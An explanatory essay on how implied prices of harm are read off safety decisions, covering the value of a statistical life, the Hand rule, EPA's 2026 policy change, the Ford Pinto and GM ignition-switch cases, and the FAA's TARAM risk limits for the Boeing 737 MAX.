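# How AI developers implicitly price harms when deciding whether to ship or patch

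## What it means to put a price on a harm

A company that releases a product with a known risk, or delays fixing a known fault, accepts some harm in exchange for money, time or usefulness. The implied price of that harm is the value per death or injury at which the decision's benefits would equal the harm. Carmakers, aviation regulators and drug regulators have sometimes written such values down. AI developers seldom do, so anyone who wants to know theirs has to infer them from what the companies release, withdraw, filter and delay, using a method from the economics of safety regulation.

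Suppose a firm has sold one million heaters when its engineers find a fault. Over the life of each heater, the fault has a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing someone and a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. A repair would cost $5 per heater, or $5 million in all, and would eliminate the danger. The firm has to decide whether to pay for it.

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, summed over outcomes. For the heaters, it is two deaths and ten serious injuries. The actual count might be zero or five, and nobody can say in advance who the victims would be. For its $5 million, the firm can buy a very small reduction in risk for each of a million households.

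### The value of a statistical life

Economists value such reductions with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount a population would pay to prevent one expected death, derived from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so that on average it will kill one of them. If each would pay $1,420 to remove the risk, the group would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death. Dividing one person's payment by that person's risk, $1,420 ÷ (1/10,000), gives the same amount. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current federal figure for transport, for analyses with a base year of 2025.

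The name can mislead, because the people in the example have put a value on a small change in their odds of dying, and none of them has agreed to die for $14.2 million. An older measure did try to value the person. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) recounts that analysts in the 1960s and 1970s valued a life saved at the victim's expected earnings, meaning the output that society would lose. On that measure, a retired person with no earnings is worth nothing. Analysts abandoned it because people do not value their family and friends mainly for their earning capacity, and because studies of what people will pay for safety offered a more complete measure.

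Safety is rarely sold separately, so economists have to infer what people would pay for it. The most widely cited evidence comes from wages. If two jobs match in everything except danger, and the riskier one carries an extra 1 in 25,000 chance of death each year and pays $568 more, then the workers who take it are accepting $14.2 million per expected death. Real jobs never match that closely, so researchers use statistical methods to separate the premium for danger from other influences on pay. They also have to assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. Studies of what people spend on safer cars or bicycle helmets use the same logic and have similar problems, since a buyer may also care how the helmet looks.

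Surveys are the other main method. A researcher can describe a risk exactly and ask about choices that no market offers, but the answers are hypothetical. Someone who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk should also be willing to pay about twice as much to remove a 2 in 10,000 risk, but the U.S. Department of Transportation notes that survey answers have not reliably risen in proportion to the risk.

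For its 2013 update, the department convened five economists, who unanimously told it to use only recent wage studies that drew on a complete federal census of workplace deaths. It identified 15 and averaged the estimates from nine, which ranged from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, with a mean of $9.14 million. Two of the studies it left out had produced estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, which it judged implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The department's figure has since risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, entirely because of adjustments for inflation and real incomes.

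The department's 2016 scale values injuries as fractions of the VSL, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.593 for a critical one. A serious injury counts as 0.105, or about $1.5 million at the 2025 VSL. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the agency that regulates trucks and buses, still values lost quality of life after a crash as a fraction of the VSL.

### Reading a price off a decision

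A regulator starts with a value per death and asks whether a safety measure is worth its cost. An outsider can instead start with a firm's decision and work backward to what it implies about that value. If a fix costs C and is expected to avert D deaths, it is worth adopting when V × D is greater than C, where V is the value per death. The break-even value, the price per unit of harm at which benefit equals cost, is therefore C/D. The firm acts as if V were below C/D if it declines the fix and above C/D if it adopts it.

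For the heaters, counting deaths alone, C/D is $5 million divided by two, or $2.5 million per death. The firm implicitly values preventing a death at more than that if it pays for the repair, and at less if it declines. The ten serious injuries add 10 × 0.105 = 1.05 death-equivalents, which lowers the break-even value to about $1.6 million. Both figures are far below the federal value of $14.2 million, so by that standard the firm should pay. The U.S. Department of Transportation recommends calculating this ratio, which it calls the "break-even" VSL, to check whether a rule is justified at an ordinary value per death or only at one near the edge of plausibility.

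A single decision bounds the implied price on only one side. A firm that refused the heater repair could have put the price of a death at $2.4 million or at zero. Several decisions together can bound the price on both sides. If the same firm had paid for a different repair that cost $1 million per death averted, its implied price would lie between $1 million and $2.5 million.

American speed limits provide a real example. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) reasoned that states that raised the limit must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. They found that the higher limit raised speeds by about 3.5% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In the 21 adopting states with complete data, drivers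 saved about 125,000 hours per additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. Since the states accepted the trade, $1.54 million is an upper bound on the value they placed on a life. One of the nine wage studies behind the federal figure put the VSL at $4.7 million in 1997 dollars, about three times as much.

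That gap may mean that state legislatures valued drivers' lives less than the drivers did, or that few legislators expected deaths to rise by 35%. The calculation should use the D that the decision-makers believed in when they chose, but an outsider usually has only the D that emerged later. The difference can reverse the conclusion. If the heater firm's engineers had honestly estimated a tenth of a death instead of two deaths, the break-even value would have been $50 million, and declining the repair would have been consistent with a VSL of $14.2 million or even three times that. A firm that never estimated D has not revealed a price in any useful sense, though it is fair to ask why it made no estimate.

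The inference also fails when something other than cost and deaths drove the choice. A firm may delay a repair because it might introduce a new fault, or because too few engineers are available. It may make a repair because the law requires it or because a journalist is asking questions. Spending prompted by press attention reflects how much the firm fears bad publicity and doesn't reveal its price for a life. Outsiders also tend to underestimate what a repair costs, because they know the bill for parts and labour but miss the lost sales or the delay to other work. An implied price is most trustworthy when documents from the time show what the firm knew, what the fix would have cost and which alternatives it had.

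### What the firm itself pays

The VSL is a social price, based on what the people at risk would pay to be safer, and the firm does not have to pay it. The firm's private price per death is closer to the chance that a court holds it liable multiplied by the award. If the heater firm expects to be liable for three deaths in ten, at $3 million each, its private price is $900,000 per death. Two deaths then cost it $1.8 million and the repair costs $5 million, so a firm that counts only its own costs would not make the repair. At the social price, the same two deaths cost $28.4 million. Courts would have to award about $47 million per death to make the private price equal the social price at those odds.

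Actual awards follow no such rule. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein 2005) reports then-recent wrongful-death awards ranging from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions. This is partly because tort law in most states, according to the paper, leaves out the loss of life itself and concentrates on lost income. Regulators abandoned a similar measure and now use a fixed value of a statistical life. Fines, lost customers and the cost of a later recall all raise the private price, sometimes by a lot. Still, a low implied price may reflect weak liability more than the managers' character.

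Negligence law has its own version of the break-even sum. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B < PL. He held that the barge company should have had someone aboard during working hours, so it had to bear part of the loss.

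Dividing both sides by P gives B/P < L, which is the comparison of C/D with V in different notation. The court supplies the value of the loss, and its finding can depend on that value. For the heaters, counting deaths alone, a court that valued each death at $3 million would compare an expected loss of $6 million with a $5 million repair and find the firm negligent. At $2 million per death, the expected loss would be $4 million, and the court would not find the firm negligent. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one modern economists of law attribute to him. The economists' version, which corresponds to C/D, compares the cost of each additional precaution with the harm it would prevent.

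### Objections to pricing lives

Many people dislike putting a price on harm. One complaint is that richer people can pay more for safety, so values taken straight from behaviour would make a banker's life worth more than a cleaner's. US agencies avoid this by using a single figure, and the U.S. Department of Transportation tells its analysts to apply it regardless of the age or income of the people affected. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) sets out the case for this practice, including that it respects the equality of persons and takes harm to poor people as seriously as harm to wealthy ones. The paper also records strenuous objections. The economic objection is that poor people often end up paying for protection through higher prices or lower wages, so a uniform figure can make them buy more safety than they would choose when they need the money for rent.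 This objection is weaker when a firm is deciding whether to repair, at its own expense, something it has already sold.

Age raises a similar problem. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued the life of anyone under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one VSL for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the doubling rested on four survey studies, with samples that included parents in Milan and Orlando, and that none of the studies dealt with consumer products. It also objected that the value would oddly halve on a person's eighteenth birthday, and that the doubling raised the suspicion that the commission was inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted. Parents may well value a child's safety more highly than their own, but the commission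 holds that the evidence does not yet show by how much.

A harder objection concerns consent. Wage studies observe people who took a risk and received something in return, whereas the owner of a faulty heater neither agreed to the risk nor gets anything for it. Yet the test only compares totals. A firm that saved $30 million through a choice that caused two expected deaths would pass with each death valued at $14.2 million, even if the whole saving went to shareholders. The usual reply is that a firm that ships has accepted some risk on other people's behalf whether or not it names a price, and a stated figure at least lets them see the terms and dispute them. That is a good argument for stating the figure, but it does not show that the people exposed have been treated fairly. To show that, the firm would need to warn them, compensate them or give them a way out.

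An analyst pricing deaths far in the future must decide whether to discount them. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, a review of work by Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, describes their criticism that economists wrongly discount future lives at the same annual rate as money, about 7%. At that rate, a death twenty years away counts for about a quarter as much as a death today, or $3.7 million instead of $14.2 million. Defenders of discounting answer that an analyst who discounts costs but not deaths will always find it better to wait, since the same money invested for another year could save more people later. Most deaths from a faulty product come soon, so the dispute makes little difference in that case.

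The VSL also holds only for small risks. A person who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would, at the same rate, pay $1.42 million to remove a 1 in 10 chance, and few people have that much. The U.S. Department of Transportation accepts that payments stop rising in proportion to risk once they are a substantial part of a year's income. The heater fault's risk of 1 in 500,000 is well within the range where the VSL applies. But multiplying the VSL by a country's population is a poor way to estimate what people would pay to avoid an extreme catastrophe.

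A figure such as $14.2 million suggests false precision, because it is an average of nine estimates and depends on several judgment calls. Alongside its 2015 figure of $9.6 million, the department told analysts to test $5.4 million and $13.4 million. It acknowledged that it could not attach probabilities to the range, and warned against treating any of the numbers as a line between justified and unjustified actions. For many decisions, the imprecision doesn't matter. The heater repair breaks even at $2.5 million per death, which is below the lowest of these figures, so an analyst who distrusts the central estimate reaches the same answer.

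### The EPA stops counting

The objection from false precision became federal policy in 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released an economic analysis of a new rule on gas turbines. In that analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine airborne particles (PM2.5), which contribute to heart and lung disease. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions in tons and would resume using dollar values once it was confident enough in the modelling. The turbine rule was projected to cut nitrogen oxides by only 15 to 296 tons in 2032, but according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*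 (2026), the policy covers every proposal from the agency's air office, including the repeal of greenhouse gas limits on power plants.

Some of the agency's reasons have merit. It had often used a national average benefit per ton of pollution when it lacked time for full modelling, even though a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released over empty land. It also argued that health effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, and that single figures had led the public to think the agency knew more than it did.

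Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer these points one by one. Hubbell led the team that built EPA's software for estimating the benefits of clean air, so is not a neutral party, but the reply is specific. That software routinely reports ranges as well as single figures. Scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed and supported the methods, and most of the evidence suggests that PM2.5 continues to cause harm below the legal limit. On the VSL, they cite a 2025 OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries. They also point out that EPA did not hold costs to the same standard. The turbine analysis gives compliance costs to three significant figures, with a present value of $19.4 million at a 3% discount rate, and contains one short paragraph on their uncertainty.

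Lisa Robinson makes the central point in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*: "Uncertainty does not equal zero." Her example is the national standard for PM2.5, one of EPA's largest recent rules. For 2032, the agency had estimated costs of about $590 million, benefits of over $22 billion and at least 2,000 deaths averted. Dividing cost by deaths, without assuming a value of a statistical life (VSL), gives a break-even value of at most $295,000 per death, before counting heart attacks or asthma cases. That is about a fiftieth of the transport department's figure of $14.2 million, at which the rule would cover its costs if it averted only 42 deaths. Doubt about the exact VSL cannot overturn this result, and doubt about the health modelling would have to be enormous to do so.

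The new policy is so damaging to analysis because readers cannot do even this rough check with a count of tons. Calculating a break-even value requires D, and as Robinson explains, we can learn almost nothing about health from emissions alone until someone estimates who breathes the pollution and what it does to them. If EPA had published expected deaths without pricing them, readers could have applied their own value.

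The agency rejects the charge that it has set the value of life at zero. Its spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetising an effect is different from not considering or valuing it. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress wrote most of the Clean Air Act so that EPA sets limits without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost at all when it sets national air quality standards, which include the PM2.5 standard in Robinson's example. Presidential orders require the cost-benefit comparisons, and courts do not enforce those orders. The change therefore affects how the government chooses and defends its policies more than it affects the legal test a rule must pass. Hubbell and Krupnick accept that the comparisons often cannot be the legal basis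 for a rule, but regard them as a critical part of its public justification. They expect that leaving deaths unvalued will bias the agency towards rules that are too weak.

EPA rolled back the greenhouse gas standards for power plants in September 2026. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, puts the health benefits lost through that repeal alone at more than double EPA's estimate of the cost savings. Its models project that the finalised and proposed rollbacks for vehicles and power plants would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

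## Ford's Pinto and General Motors' ignition switch

In 1973, Ford analysts assessed a measure to prevent fuel fires using the kind of calculation that EPA has now stopped doing. Their memo became notorious, largely because readers misunderstood its purpose. General Motors (GM) faced a comparable choice over a faulty ignition switch in 2007, but only an estimate of what a recall would cost has come to light from that decision.

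### Ford's figures

The Pinto was a small, cheap car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to make inexpensive improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found them unprofitable. The magazine printed the figures from the memo under the heading *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). The table repeats them with recalculated totals.

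| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths averted | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries averted | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles averted | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| Cars to modify | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks to modify | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
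| **All costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The arithmetic is correct, although the printed version rounds the cost down to $137 million. On Ford's figures, the change fails the cost-benefit test because it would cost $11 per vehicle, almost three times the $3.96 benefit.

After subtracting the value of the injuries and vehicles, the break-even value per death is ($137.5 million − $12.06 million − $1.47 million) ÷ 180, or about $690,000. This calculation keeps the price of a burn injury at $67,000, about a third of the original price of a death. If the two prices rise in proportion, the break-even value drops to about $566,000.

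The measure failed Ford's cost-benefit test because its analysts valued each death at $200,000. The federal value of a statistical life for 2012 was $9.1 million, or about $1.8 million in 1973 dollars, since consumer prices rose roughly fivefold between those years. At that value, preventing the 180 deaths alone would have been worth $324 million, more than twice the measure's cost. Americans had lower incomes in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but even half of $1.8 million is above the break-even value.

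Their other inputs were uncertain too. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on legal and moral blame in the case, notes that in 1983 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that its fuel-system standard had cut the fatality rate by 27%, or 400 lives a year. The agency later concluded that the standard had reduced fires in car crashes but had not affected deaths. The standard covered more kinds of crash than Ford's memo did, but the reversal shows how hard it was to estimate the deaths averted, even with years of crash data.

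### What the memo was for

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) partly supports the usual story that Ford used this calculation to decide against moving the Pinto's fuel tank. Viscusi, an economist who has spent decades estimating the VSL, accepts that the memo concerned fires in rollovers and that Ford wrote it because it expected a new federal rule. But he also writes that Ford had concluded from a risk analysis that the less safe design was preferable, and he takes the $200,000 to be a typical court award for a death.

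The legal scholar Gary Schwartz disputed the usual story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to WardsAuto, a trade publication that summarised his findings, the memo covered rollovers in all vehicles sold in the United States. It put a value on life because regulators did, and it had nothing to do with what Ford might owe in court.

The memo's contents support Schwartz's account. Its heading refers to the "static rollover test" in a federal standard, whereas the Pinto's notorious weakness was in rear collisions. It covers 12.5 million vehicles, including 1.5 million light trucks, but when it was written Ford had not yet sold even the roughly two million Pintos that Mother Jones counted on the road in 1977. The dates also conflict with the usual story, because the Pinto in the most famous lawsuit was built in October 1971, well before the memo. Even the Center for Auto Safety,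 a campaign group fiercely critical of Ford, says Ford used the analysis to oppose a NHTSA standard, though it dates the memo to 1972. A textbook page from Oxford University Press also calls it the memo that Ford sent to the agency.

Schwartz is also right about the source of the $200,000 figure, which a teaching case from the business school AGSM traces to NHTSA. The case itemises a total of $200,725 per death. Lost productivity makes up about $173,000 of that, and the rest includes hospital bills, property damage and the cost of administering insurance. A regulator adding up the cost of accidents to society would include these items, but a court would not calculate a wrongful-death award that way. Viscusi supports his account only with a general 2003 article on how to calculate compensation for wrongful death.

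His main criticism still holds after the correction. Court awards and NHTSA's figure both consisted mostly of lost earnings, the measure regulators later abandoned. Ford's analysts used the official figure of their day, which was far too low.

The memo is therefore weak evidence of Ford's own price for a life. In it, Ford argued to a regulator, in the regulator's terms, against a rule that would have cost the whole industry $137.5 million. Ford's opposition is consistent with any price below about $690,000 per death, including zero.

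### What Ford knew about the Pinto

Better evidence about the Pinto comes from a lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was permanently disfigured. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that amount in 1981.

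Ford's engineers had crashed a production Pinto into a fixed barrier at 21 miles per hour. The impact tore the filler neck from the tank, and a bolt head on the differential housing punctured the tank. The court listed what various remedies would have cost per car. A shield between the housing and the tank would have cost $2.35, and a nylon bladder inside the tank $5.25 to $8. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would together have cost $15.30, and would have made the tank safe when hit at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car the size of the one that hit Gray.

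In April 1971, senior managers met to discuss a report on how proposed federal fuel-system standards would affect Ford's finances. The report recommended waiting until 1976 to add a bladder or a protective "flak suit" to the fuel tanks of all affected Ford cars, which would save $10.9 million. That saving equals the value of about six lives at $1.8 million per death, or about 55 at NHTSA's $200,000. The court found evidence that Ford had weighed "human lives and limbs against corporate profits", but the passage it quotes from the report contains only costs. The passage doesn't estimate how many people the delay would kill, and without that estimate nobody can calculate the price Ford's managers put on a life.

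The main witness on their motives was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests. He testified that top management knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money. The appeal court had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that had won, so its account is not a neutral history. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, studied original documents, interviewed people and concluded that there had never been a "decision" to market an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was the routine product of separate departments. That may describe how a large company works, but managers at the April 1971 meeting still had a specific delay and a specific saving to consider.

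Whether the fixes were worth their cost depends on how many people they would have saved, and the data are mixed. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites a trial exhibit in which Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all cars. A different Ford analysis covered deaths in rear-end fires between 1975 and 1980 and found a rate of 2.74 for the Pinto and 2.24 for other compacts. If those are also annual rates per million cars, two million Pintos had one extra death a year, or ten over a ten-year life.

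At $1.8 million each, ten deaths would justify spending about $9 per car, before counting burn injuries. The $2.35 shield is well below that limit, and Ford fitted a plastic shield when it recalled the cars in 1978. The $15.30 package would not be justified if it only brought the Pinto level with its rivals. It would need to prevent 17 deaths, which is possible if a stronger car would have been safer than the average compact. At $200,000 per death, it would need to prevent 153. The rates are rough, partly because the comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had a rear engine and its fuel tank elsewhere, and because Pintos from the last years had the improved design.

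### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related GM models could slip from "run" to "off" while the car was moving. The engine then lost power, and the airbags might not deploy in a crash. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress that the company had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost about $100 million. GM began the recall in February 2014. The fix window, the time a product stays in use between discovery of a fault and its repair, was therefore at least seven years. Viscusi recounts that GM warned neither its customers nor the regulator during that time.

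GM eventually attributed 124 deaths to the switch. Dividing $100 million by 124 gives an implied price of at most about $0.8 million per death, less than a tenth of the federal value for 2012.

But GM's managers did not have that number in 2007. When the recall began, the company put the toll at 13, which gives $7.7 million per death. That is slightly below the federal value, and closer still when the federal value is converted to 2007 dollars. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which gives $2 million per death. The estimate changes by a factor of almost ten depending on when the deaths are counted. The calculation should also leave out people who had already died by the time of a 2007 recall, since it could not have saved them.

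The estimated cost of the recall also changed. In 2014 GM recalled almost 2.2 million vehicles because of the switch, including model years that the 2007 estimate had left out, and later cost estimates reached $700 million. Dividing $700 million by 124 deaths gives $5.6 million per death. All of these per-death figures are below $9.1 million, so the recall passes a cost-benefit test on each of them. They support the judgment that GM should have acted, but they vary too much to show what price GM put on a life.

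An earlier document, a 2005 email from a GM engineering manager to colleagues, avoids most of this difficulty. It put the cost of a better switch at 90 cents per vehicle, plus $400,000 for machinery. For all 2.2 million vehicles GM later recalled, the total would have been under $2.4 million. At the federal value of a statistical life, that is worth paying to prevent about a quarter of one expected death. An engineer who thought the fault would more likely than not kill someone over the life of the cars could have justified the switch without foreseeing 13 deaths, let alone 124.

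GM's organisation made such a thought hard to record. Its staff had classed the fault as a customer convenience issue, not a safety issue. The company commissioned the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate the failure, and Viscusi points out that Valukas's 315-page report of 2014 mentions no study of the switch's safety. Valukas described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at their colleagues to show that someone else was responsible. Valukas found that this habit had persisted for years in the Cobalt investigation.

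NHTSA's settlement with GM included a confidential company memo on language. In it, GM told staff to keep to engineering facts and gave examples of words to avoid in reports and presentations. The examples included "safety", "defect", "dangerous" and "problem", as well as lurid terms that any company's lawyers might object to, such as "deathtrap", "Corvair-like" and "you're toast". In another memo, GM discouraged people who drove company cars from writing that a fault was "a lawsuit waiting to happen". An engineer who followed this advice could still report the cost of a recall, but would have struggled to explain why GM should conduct one.

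NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the defect. That is about $282,000 for each of the 124 deaths. GM also paid victims through its compensation fund, so its total cost per death was higher, but the fine did little to bring that cost closer to the value of a statistical life.

### What juries do with a written price

Viscusi suggests that GM had learned from its experience in court to keep this silence. In 1973, the same year as Ford's memo, a GM engineer named Edward Ivey wrote an analysis of fires caused by leaking fuel. He estimated that at most 650 to 1,000 people a year died in accidents with such fires, valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing every fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that it was impossible to put a value on human life and that no design could prevent all such fires in a car that ran on flammable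 fuel.

Lawyers used the Ivey memo against GM for decades. In one case, a man had burned to death after a drunk driver hit his pickup truck, and the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages. The jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that "they knew", meaning GM had known about the risk. In 1999 another jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. One juror told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

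The plaintiffs in the Malibu case argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank nine inches, at a cost of $8.59 per car. On Ivey's figures, that was almost four times what the change was worth. The change would have broken even at $200,000 × 8.59 ÷ 2.20, or about $780,000 per death, close to the figure for Ford's rollover measure. A VSL of $1.8 million would have reversed the result in both memos. It would still have narrowly reversed GM's if moving the tank had prevented only half the deaths.

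Using a higher value for life might not have protected either company in court. Viscusi gave almost 700 adults who were eligible for jury service hypothetical cases that varied in whether the company had done a risk analysis and what value it had put on a life. Respondents punished companies more for having done an analysis. Many wanted punitive damages even when the company had used a figure as high as the regulators' own, and they chose larger awards when the company's figure was higher. His explanation is that jurors want to send a message and do so by awarding more than the company's figure. If a company valued a life at $1 million, a juror can send that message with a $2 million award, but if it used $7 million, the same juror may award $10 million.

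If real juries behave like this, a company that gives safety more weight and puts that in writing can expect a larger penalty than one that gives it less. Hindsight makes this worse, because Ford's analysts were comparing a $137.5 million cost with a small risk spread over 12.5 million vehicles, while a juror who has met the victim compares a life with the $11 cost of fixing one vehicle.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and other critics disputed Viscusi's conclusions, and there are good reasons to be careful with them. Reading a few paragraphs about an imaginary company is a poor substitute for hearing six months of evidence, as the Grimshaw jury did. Real juries may also be punishing companies for something other than analysis. The trial judge told the Grimshaw jurors that the law did not require Ford to build the safest possible car. The California Court of Appeal found malice because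 management knew the crash test results and went ahead anyway. A company that knew as much and put nothing in writing would be just as culpable but harder to catch. The court also considered punitive damages the most effective remedy consumers had against dangerous designs, because safety standards and criminal law had not protected them adequately.

California law also allowed manufacturers to weigh safety against cost. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the state's supreme court had ruled that a manufacturer could defend a design by showing that its benefits outweighed its risks. The law encouraged such comparisons, but Schwartz thought that many companies still hesitated to make them because jurors found them unconscionable.

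The headline awards also overstate what companies paid. A judge cut the punitive damages in the Malibu case to around $1 billion. In a Texas case over a seat-belt part, where the plaintiffs' expert had described Ford's cost-benefit method to the jury, an appeals court threw out the punitive award. The final $3.5 million award in Grimshaw was about a third of what delaying the fuel-tank measures would have saved Ford, though Ford faced other lawsuits. An award of $125 million still makes an impression on the lawyers who advise a company's engineers on what to put in writing, even if a judge later cuts it.

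Viscusi calls his account of GM's culture a reasonable hypothesis and concedes that nobody has established the causal link. People in large organisations avoid owning problems for many reasons, so the nod and the salute could have developed without any fear of lawsuits. The list of forbidden words is harder to explain without that fear, because it fits a company that expected its documents to be used in court. Viscusi argues that firms need some legal protection before they will resume writing cost-benefit analyses of safety.

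Ford and Ivey both valued a death at $200,000, which was too low. Because they wrote the figure down, outsiders can replace it with $1.8 million and find that the rejected measures were probably worth buying. GM's 2007 estimate can't be corrected this way because it doesn't count deaths.

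## How long the Boeing 737 MAX flew with a known software fault

Unlike GM, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted deaths when it assessed a software fault in the Boeing 737 MAX in December 2018. The agency estimated how many people the fault would kill over the life of the fleet, and how many it would kill before Boeing could repair it. It compared the deaths expected before the repair with a written limit of three and let the aircraft keep flying.

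The fault was in MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS would push again. To stop it altogether, they had to use a separate cutout switch.

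### The FAA's formula

The FAA calculates such risks with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). A draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, intended to replace the 2011 edition, gives this formula for faults that don't become more likely as an aircraft ages:

Expected deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

The first four terms give the number of failures. F is how often the failure occurs per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ is the number of aircraft and T is the number of days. If every aircraft has the same design error, F is how often the error is triggered, which in the case of MCAS means how often a sensor fails. CP, the conditional probability, is the chance that a failure leads to disaster. FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the number of people a disaster kills for each person aboard. EO, exposed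 occupants, is the number aboard, which engineers normally take to be the aircraft's full capacity.

The FAA assumed the 737 MAX fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft. It projected 15.4 fatal crashes if nobody corrected the software, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The agency's worksheet, printed in a U.S. House hearing record, projects 2,920.9 deaths, or about 190 per crash. The FAA expected five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board, a fatal injury ratio of 1.05, so these figures imply about 181 people per aircraft.

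The FAA also assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired. If the conditional probability included nothing else, the projection implies 15.4 ÷ 0.01 = 1,540 sensor failures over the life of the fleet. Marco News gives that life as 45 years, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives 30.

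### The limit of three deaths

The FAA compares its results with several guidelines. For aircraft with at least 150 people aboard, it counts expected deaths. For smaller aircraft, it counts weighted events, where each accident is multiplied by the share of people aboard who die. The table shows the guidelines in the draft handbook.

| Decision | Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fault needs a mandatory fix | Expected deaths over the remaining life of the fleet | 3 |
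| | Weighted events over the same period | 0.02 |
| | Risk of death per person per flight hour | 1 in 10 million |
| How long the fix may take | Expected deaths before the fix | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident |
| | Weighted events before the fix | 0.02, or 0.0067 in the same circumstances |
| Whether to restrict flights in the meantime | Risk of death per person per flight hour | Consider urgent action above 1 in 1 million; no passenger service above 1 in 100,000 |

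The two fleet measures agree at 150 people, since 0.02 × 150 = 3. An engineer finds the time available for a fix by setting expected deaths to three and solving the formula for T. A fault expected to kill 0.3 people a month would reach the limit in ten months. The FAA describes three deaths as a maximum and tells its staff to correct faults as soon as reasonably practical, but the guidelines do not require the agency to act.

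"Three expected deaths" is misleading for an airliner, because crashes rarely kill three people. If a crash would kill all 190 people on board, three expected deaths means a 1 in 63 chance of a crash.

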